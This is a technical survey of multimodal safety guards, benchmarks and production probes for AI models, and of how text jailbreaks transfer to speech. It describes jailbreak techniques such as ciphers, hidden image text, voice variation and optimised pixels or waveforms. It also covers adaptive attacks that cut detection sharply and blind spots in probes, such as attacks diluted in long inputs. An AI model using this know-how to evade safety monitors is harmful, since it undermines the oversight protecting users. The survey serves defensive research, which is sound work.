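The guard model is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni fine-tuned on about 210,000 examples. Its training data included critiques that larger models wrote after seeing the correct labels, so the critiques justify known verdicts and may differ from the reasoning needed to reach them. Even so, training with critiques raised F1 by 1.2 to 2.1 points in each modality, compared with training on labels alone. Leaving a modality out of training lowered F1 on that modality by only 3.4 points for text, 1.5 for images and 2.3 for video. Most of what the guard learned about harm evidently carries over between input types, provided the underlying model can already interpret them.

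Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, train a guard to write its reasoning before its verdicts on the request and on the answer. It first imitates reasoning written by larger models for 181,000 examples. Reinforcement learning then concentrates on examples that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If both verdicts are correct and the output follows the required format, the reward is

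R = 1 − β tanh(max(0, L − L₀) / L₀)

where L is the length of the output, L₀ is a target length and β sets the largest penalty. With β = 0.2 and a target of 200 tokens, a correct output of 300 tokens earns 0.91. An output with only one correct verdict earns 0.5 whatever its length, so the guard has no reason to cut its reasoning short on hard cases. This reward reduced the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 without lowering F1. All the versions in this comparison reason before judging, so it does not show how much the reasoning itself contributes.

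The 7-billion-parameter guard had an average F1 of 82.0% on text requests, 92.4% on images, 81.2% on video and 86.0% on audio. The best text-only guard in the comparison scored 84.3% on text, so the guard loses little on text by accepting every input type. The image score is probably inflated, because the guard had trained on examples from four of the five image collections in the test. Audio scores varied widely, from 45% on MuTox, a multilingual collection for detecting toxic speech, to between 80% and 100% on four other collections.

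### Omni-UBench

Developers' own tests are hard to compare because each team chooses its own data. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 37 existing collections into a benchmark of about 184,000 inputs. The inputs cover the four modalities separately and in combinations of two or three. About 22% are benign, and more than half are jailbreaks of 22 types, including harmful requests in ciphers, writing hidden in pictures and distorted speech.

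The benchmark measures three things:

- *Safety* is how well a guard detects ordinary harmful requests and jailbreaks.
- *Utility* is the share of ordinary benign inputs that it passes.
- *Reliability* is how rarely it flags two kinds of artificial benign input. One kind pairs a harmless picture, recording or video with a stock phrase common in jailbreaks. The other replaces the content with filler, such as a blank image or silence.

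Four language models voted on new labels where the original ones were missing or unclear, and people corrected cases with low agreement. For some pictures and recordings, the models received only a caption or a transcript, so a recording that was harmful only in its tone of voice could be labeled "safe".

Wang and colleagues tested seven general omni-modal models, prompted to act as guards, and eight dedicated guards. Three of the dedicated guards were general models that the team fine-tuned on separate examples from many of the collections used in the test, which gave them an advantage. The table shows scores out of 100 for some of the models, calculated from the published results. The balanced score is the geometric mean of the other three scores, so one very low score pulls it down sharply.

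| Guard | Safety | Utility | Reliability | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 (general model) | 85.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (general model) | 88.6 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 87.6 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, fine-tuned by the team | 87.2 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (general model) | 73.5 | 94.0 | 88.6 | 84.9 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 85.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 77.7 |
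| MultiGuard (hidden-state classifier) | 83.5 | 96.3 | 26.4 | 59.7 |

The two highest-scoring models were general-purpose models with no training as guards. Both are probably too expensive to run on every request, but their scores suggest that a guard's general understanding matters at least as much as its safety training. A high safety score alone doesn't show that a guard is useful. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 80.3 on safety but only 34.5 on utility, because it flagged most benign inputs.

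The next table shows the results by input type. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful inputs the guard caught, and the second is the share of ordinary benign inputs it flagged. The harmful and benign inputs come from different collections.

| Guard | Text | Image with text | Audio with text | Video with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 89% / 1% | 90% / 1% | 93% / 2% | 79% / 2% |
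| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92% / 9% | 95% / 2% | 96% / 3% | 86% / 14% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 86% / 2% | 44% / 3% | 86% / 2% | 53% / 5% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 87% / 1% | 98% / 21% | 95% / 37% | 73% / 47% |
| MultiGuard | 96% / 13% | 98% / 0% | 97% / 2% | 99% / 0% |

The two reasoning guards make opposite kinds of errors, although both started from Qwen2.5-Omni. OmniGuard rarely raises false alarms but misses more than half of harmful image-text pairs, even though it caught 93% of harmful images without text. GuardReasoner-Omni catches nearly all the pairs but flags a fifth of ordinary questions about pictures and more than a third of those with audio. Wang and colleagues describe GuardReasoner-Omni as a guard for text, images and video only, so they may have tested a version that had not yet been trained on audio.

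MultiGuard's detection rates are almost perfect outside text, but it did poorly in the reliability tests. It flagged 84% of harmless pictures paired with a stock jailbreak phrase, and between 55% and 90% of inputs whose content the team had replaced with filler. Its high detection rates may therefore come largely from recognising the usual wording and format of attacks. Users seldom send blank pictures, so the filler test is a poor measure of everyday false alarms, but it shows that the classifier can label an input "unsafe" when it contains nothing unsafe. The team tested its own rebuild of MultiGuard on Qwen2.5-Omni, and the original may behave better. OmniGuard flagged at most 8% of inputs in any reliability test.

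Video without text was the hardest input for most guards. MiMo-V2.5 caught 65% of harmful videos, Gemini-2.5-Flash 31%, OmniGuard 26% and GuardReasoner-Omni only 8%. Yet GuardReasoner-Omni had an F1 of 97% on SafeWatch, a different video collection, which had supplied some of its training data, so a guard that does well on one collection may still fail on another.

Most guards also did poorly when neither the picture nor the text was harmful by itself. On SIUO, a set of 150 such inputs, the guards caught 39% on average. OmniGuard caught 8% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 71%. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 73%, but it flags so many benign pictures that it would catch some of these by chance.

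Small guards understand ciphers less well than large models do. On one set of enciphered requests, both reasoning guards caught none, while Gemini-2.5-Flash caught them all. But inability to decode the text can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2.5-Omni-7B went from catching none to catching 75% after the team fine-tuned it. It had perhaps learned to treat any unusual encoding as suspicious.

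Two of the team's own guards had no video in their safety training, so they test whether that training transfers to an unseen modality. After that training, the share of harmful videos without accompanying text that they caught rose from 13% to 46% for Qwen3-Omni-30B and from 15% to 51% for MiniCPM-o-4.5. Both still allowed at least 98% of ordinary benign videos. But the share of harmless videos with a stock jailbreak phrase that MiniCPM-o-4.5 flagged also rose, from 12% to 74%, so part of what transferred was a tendency to flag particular phrases.

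Four of the strongest guards were about 90% accurate on crime and fraud but only 55% accurate on sensitive topics such as politics and ethics. Better perception would not resolve every such case, because the right verdict on these topics depends on the operator's policy.

### Converting everything to text

The simplest way to unify defences is to turn every input into text. Software transcribes speech and reads the writing in images, and a text filter checks the result. The operator then needs only one filter and one threshold, and can use text guards, the most mature kind. This should work well for harmful requests spoken aloud or written on a picture, because the harm is in the words.

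Zhu and colleagues argue that converting audio to a transcript loses hostile tone, urgency and background sounds, though they do not measure how much this reduces detection. For example, "I know where you live" can be a friendly remark or a threat depending on the tone, but the transcript is the same. Many audio tests would not reveal this loss because they use written requests read aloud by a speech synthesiser.

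A guard that reads only text will miss a bomb in a photograph. A caption, as used in DefenSee, can supply the word "bomb", but the guard will still miss any detail the caption leaves out.

Discarding information about how a voice sounds may also help. Some attacks repeat a spoken request in different accents, emotions or languages until one version gets through. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on ten models that accept audio, with and without VoiceShield, a guard built on the speech-recognition model Whisper. VoiceShield cut the success rate of spoken text jailbreaks from 17.6% to 0.4%, but the success rate of attacks that vary the voice fell only from 45.8% to 44.1%. Refusals of benign requests rose from 17.1% to 30.7%. A change of accent or emotion should leave the transcript much the same, so a text filter might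 resist these attacks better than a guard that processes audio. The filter would still need to handle every language an attacker could switch to, and Feng and colleagues did not test transcription as a defence.

### What developers run in production

Two laboratories published detailed accounts of production-scale detectors in January 2026, and both combine probes with separate models. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that looks for attempts to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's hidden states throughout every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a guard fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score is

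z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_guard

If the probe gives 2 and the guard −3, the result is −0.25, so the guard can overrule a false alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic for a month, running it alongside the existing service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the guard, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Even if every flag was a mistake, that rate is far below the false positive rates of the multimodal detectors described earlier, though a detector for one narrow subject has an easier task. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a guard on every exchange. In about 198,000 attempts by hired testers, only one attack got detailed answers to most of the eight target questions.

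Combining the probe with a guard also caught more attacks than using either alone. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe's and a guard's scores agreed less than two guards' scores did, so the probe and the guard tended to miss different attacks. Relying on a guard alone is risky because it processes inputs differently from the model it protects, but this difference is useful when a probe runs beside it.

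*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed probes now running in Gemini products. Sending the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at detecting disguised attacks, missing 21% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while the team's chosen probe missed 42%.

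Neither account shows that production probes work on anything but text. The main results for Claude give no separate figures for images or audio. Kramár and colleagues describe nine datasets of chats, code and synthetic prompts, and don't mention images or audio in any of them.

In their tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores over all positions missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long texts. For example, if 10 positions score 5 and 990 score −1, the average is −0.94 and the attack passes. Taking the highest score instead gives 5, but a long harmless text has more chances to produce one stray high score. The probe they chose averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs. A picture can add hundreds of positions to a short question, and a video many more, so a probe that averages over the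 whole input could miss a harmful question in the same way.

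## Does closer alignment between input types help the defender or the attacker?

Guo and colleagues recommend aligning modalities more closely, because models refuse less reliably when their representations of images and sound drift away from those of text. Chen and colleagues warn of an "alignment curse", in which close alignment also lets text jailbreaks work when spoken. These claims are compatible, because alignment makes a model treat speech as it treats text and so carries over both good and bad behaviour.

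### How far speech and text can differ

Suppose an attacker has a collection of text jailbreaks and a recording of each. Every input produces a hidden state z, so the texts have one distribution of hidden states, P_text, and the recordings have another, P_audio. Chen and colleagues compare the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which JailGuard uses to compare a model's answers:

KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) = average over recordings of log(P_audio(z) / P_text(z))

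The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. The theorem states that if the divergence is below δ, the probability of any set of outputs, such as harmful answers, differs between text and speech by at most √(δ/2).

To prove this, let f(z) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer from hidden state z. The attack success rate is the average of f over the texts or over the recordings. Because f is always between 0 and 1, these averages can differ by no more than the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of hidden states:

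|average of f over P_audio − average of f over P_text| ≤ TV(P_audio, P_text)

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the distance itself:

TV(P_audio, P_text) ≤ √(KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) / 2)

For example, suppose there are only two hidden states, A and B. The texts produce each half the time, while the recordings produce A 60% of the time and B 40%. The total variation distance is 0.1, and the divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. If the model answers harmfully 60% of the time in state A and always in state B, the attacks succeed 80% of the time as text and 76% as speech.

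With δ = 0.02, the theorem limits the difference in success rates to √0.01, or 10 percentage points, so a text attack that succeeds 80% of the time must succeed at least 70% of the time when spoken. The limit grows to 50 points at δ = 0.5 and 100 points at δ = 2, where it rules nothing out.

In the extreme case, a system transcribes speech and passes the transcript to a language model. If the transcript matches the original text exactly, δ is zero and the spoken attack works as well as the written one.

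### Measured divergence and transfer

Chen and colleagues tested three text jailbreak methods on five models that accept speech, using 100 harmful requests. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied. The theorem covers these average scores as well as probabilities, because both lie between 0 and 1.

The three methods averaged 0.80 as text and 0.59 as speech, while the same requests without a jailbreak scored 0.04 and 0.05. Four attacks designed for audio averaged 0.43, so attackers can already do well with methods others developed for text. Spoken jailbreaks that worked on one model often worked on others too.

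The team estimated the divergence in the final layer of two of the models. The table compares these estimates with the change in score.

| Model | Type of jailbreak | Divergence | Largest difference allowed | Score as text | Score as speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Persuasive prose | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| | Automatically discovered strategies | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
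| | Code-like formatting | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni | Persuasive prose | 3.40 | No limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| | Automatically discovered strategies | 3.13 | No limit | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| | Code-like formatting | 3.37 | No limit | 0.68 | 0.21 |

In the two cases where the theorem sets a limit, the score fell by less than the limit. But the divergence poorly predicts the size of the drop. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the jailbreaks with code-like formatting had a divergence 15 times that of the automatically discovered ones, but the score fell by about the same amount for both when they were spoken. Chen and colleagues suggest that speech distorts formatted jailbreaks because symbols and line breaks disappear or become spoken words. The recording then doesn't mean quite the same thing as the text.

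Scores fell furthest on InteractiveOmni, but its answers to 92–96% of the spoken jailbreaks contained no common refusal phrases, so refusals don't explain the drop. Its answers to speech were less harmful than its answers to text, perhaps because the model understood the recordings less well. Weak alignment between speech and text is poor protection, since that protection may disappear as soon as the developer improves the model's understanding of speech.

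To estimate the divergence, the team trained a classifier to tell audio states from text states. If the classifier gives a recording's state a probability s of being audio, the log ratio in the divergence is log(s/(1 − s)). An average of 0.02 corresponds to s of about 0.505, barely above chance, and an average of 3.3 corresponds to about 0.96.

These estimates may understate the divergence in the theorem. The classifier used only 15 numbers computed from the thousands in each hidden state. Discarding information can lower the true divergence but never raise it, so audio and text may differ in ways the classifier could not detect. The theorem also requires z to include everything that affects the answer. The team's plots show only the last position in the final layer, which determines just the first token. If the estimates use the same states, they leave out information that affects the rest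 of the answer. The results are consistent with the theorem, but they do not establish a 10-point guarantee for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

### The same limit for a detector

The theorem also applies to detectors, although Chen and colleagues do not make this argument. Suppose a detector reads the hidden states with the same layer, weights and threshold for both modalities. Let g(z) be 1 if the detector flags state z and 0 otherwise. Because g is also between 0 and 1, its average can differ between text and speech by at most √(δ/2). With δ = 0.02, a detector that catches 95% of text attacks must catch at least 85% of the same attacks when spoken.

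Chen and colleagues give the equivalent result for a model's own refusals. If text attacks have a success rate of at most ε, their spoken versions have a success rate of at most ε + √(δ/2). They leave testing this to future work, but the plain requests offer some support. The models rarely gave harmful answers to these requests in text or speech, and the divergence for them could fall below 2.

One calculation can cover the model and detector together, because an attack passes the detector and gets a harmful answer with probability f(z)(1 − g(z)), which is also between 0 and 1. If 4% of text attacks get through both, at most 14% of their spoken versions do.

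The guarantee is less useful to the defender than to the attacker, because detectors need very low false positive rates. If δ is also 0.02 for benign inputs, a detector that flags 1% of benign texts could flag up to 11% of benign recordings. When attacks are rare, nearly all of its alarms would then be false. The attacker loses little from a change of the same size, such as a fall in success rate from 80% to 70%. To guarantee that the false positive rate rises by no more than 0.1 percentage points, δ would have to be at most 0.000002. The actual rise may be much smaller than the limit allows, but an operator would have to measure the false positive rate on benign recordings to find out.

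The choice of layer also matters, because the best layers for detecting text attacks may not be the best aligned. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the divergence was large in the early layers and fell in the middle and late ones. Azov and colleagues found that SALLIE detected text attacks on Gemma-3 best in the first half of the model. If audio in Gemma-3 follows the same pattern as in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a detector tuned on text could end up using layers where the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold.

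The defender has an advantage because a detector can align the states it reads without changing those the model uses. Suppose the states for text and spoken attacks are normally distributed along one coordinate, with means of 5 and 8 respectively and a standard deviation of 1. The divergence is (8 − 5)²/2 = 4.5, so neither side has a guarantee. If the detector subtracts 3 from every audio state before scoring it, the divergence between the values it scores is zero, and it catches the same share of both kinds of attack. The model still processes the original states, so the attacker gains nothing. D'Incà and colleagues do something similar for images in MARS, which subtracts an average image state only when calculating how to steer. Real differences between modalities are more complicated than a constant shift, so subtracting a constant would usually remove only part of the divergence.

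### When alignment improves safety

Closer alignment with text improves safety if the model refuses the text version of a request, and reduces it if the text version is a successful jailbreak. Guo and colleagues computed the drift vector for their defence, ReGap, from harmful requests without jailbreaks. Models tend to refuse such requests in text, so moving the hidden states for other modalities towards text should bring the model closer to refusal. Chen and colleagues started with text jailbreaks that usually succeeded, so the same movement should help the attack.

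One of Guo and colleagues' results fits this account less well. AudioJailBench contains text jailbreaks converted to speech, and ReGap lowered their success rate on all three models tested. If ReGap simply moved the recordings' representations to where those of their text versions lie, the recordings should have succeeded about as often as the text. The text versions may have rarely worked on these models, which would explain the drop. Alternatively, ReGap may have moved the representations somewhere that neither version normally reaches, since it uses an average drift vector computed from several modalities. Testing the same jailbreaks as text, with and without ReGap, would help separate these explanations.

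### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

The theorem limits the difference between two averages, so it guarantees nothing about any particular request. Suppose eight of ten text jailbreaks succeed, and recordings of all ten produce the same hidden states but in a different order. The divergence is then zero and eight recordings succeed, but they may not be recordings of the eight texts that succeeded.

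An attacker needs to find only one attack that works. If a detector catches 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. If it catches 85% of spoken attacks, five spoken attempts give a 56% chance. An attacker who finds an input that passes may be able to reuse it.

The theorem also covers only paired inputs with the same meaning. An attacker who optimises pixels or a waveform can create an input that has no text counterpart and whose hidden state lies outside the regions occupied by ordinary texts and recordings. Pinsker's inequality still holds for such inputs, but the attacker can make their distribution diverge from that of text as much as the model allows. A detector that catches 95% of text attacks might then catch none of the new ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may deliberately disrupt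 alignment by changing the sound signal.

Attackers who leave the paired distribution can no longer rely on a text jailbreak that already works, and have to search for an input that succeeds. In Chen and colleagues' tests, changing the accent, speed or background noise of a spoken request produced an average score of only 0.23. But these changes were preset and the attackers had no access to the models' internals, so optimised perturbations could be more effective.

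A worst-case guarantee must hold for every input in a defined set, including the one an attacker would choose. Randomised smoothing provides such a guarantee within its certified radius, but the adversarial training used to make image encoders robust does not. Neither method depends on how closely text and images align.

### Tests against informed attackers

Some defences that rely on hidden states have proved weaker against attackers who knew about them. The table shows which defences researchers have tested on optimised inputs, and which they have tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. It also includes HyPE, which uses text embeddings, and FlowGuard, which uses the model's predictions, for comparison with the defences that use hidden states.

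| Defence | Type | Tested on optimised inputs? | Tested against an informed attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE | Detector | None identified in the test set | Not in the main tests |
| HyPE | Detector | Yes, text | Yes: detection fell from 99% to 12% |
| FlowGuard | Detector | Yes | Yes: AUROC fell to 0.78 at a setting where 42% of attacks succeeded |
| ReGap | Steering | Unclear | No, left to future work |
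| NullSteer | Steering | Yes, images | Yes: 19.3% of attacks succeeded, up from 13.6% |
| SafeMLLM | Training | Yes, images and text | Partly: attackers had the trained weights, and at most 1.5% of attacks succeeded on average |
| ProEAT | Training | Yes | Yes: 2–8% of attacks succeeded |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Yes | Yes, by a later team: 100% of attacks on word embeddings succeeded |

The percentages are not comparable between rows because the models, attacks and limits on the attacker differ. ReGap's entry is unclear because AudioJailBench includes versions with perturbed sound, and the 500 test recordings may have included some of these.

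SALLIE's test images include harmful requests in plain lettering and instructions hidden in screenshots, but Azov and colleagues do not describe any as having optimised pixels. About half of the text jailbreaks they used to set SALLIE's thresholds came from a study of attacks adapted to particular language models, but none of those attacks was adapted to SALLIE.

Unless a defence is tested against an informed attacker, its detection rate only describes how it performs against attackers who do not react to it. SALLIE caught 96% of image attacks on Gemma-4, for example, but that figure does not show how many it would catch if attackers changed their images in response. A missing test is not evidence that a defence is weak, either. Similarly, a detector could stay accurate when the same attacks move from text to speech and still fail against a recording designed to evade it.

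HyPE caught 93% and 67% of the attacks in two collections of optimised prompts. For the first collection, the attackers had full access to HyPE's text encoder but did not use its decision boundary. Maljkovic and colleagues then used 1,000 prompts to run a search that could also take the boundary into account. As the search gave more weight to evasion, detection fell to 80%, then 35% and finally the 12% in the table. Without this test, readers would have had little reason to expect such a drop.

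SafeMLLM was tested against attackers who had full knowledge of the defence, but they used existing attack methods rather than ones designed to defeat it. Circuit breakers did well in similar tests until a later team changed the attack.

An attack succeeds only if it evades the detector and obtains a harmful result, so the share of attempts that do both would be a more informative measure than the detection rate. HyPE detected 12% of attack prompts, but the prompts lost much of their harmful meaning in evading it, so some of the 88% that passed may no longer have been harmful.
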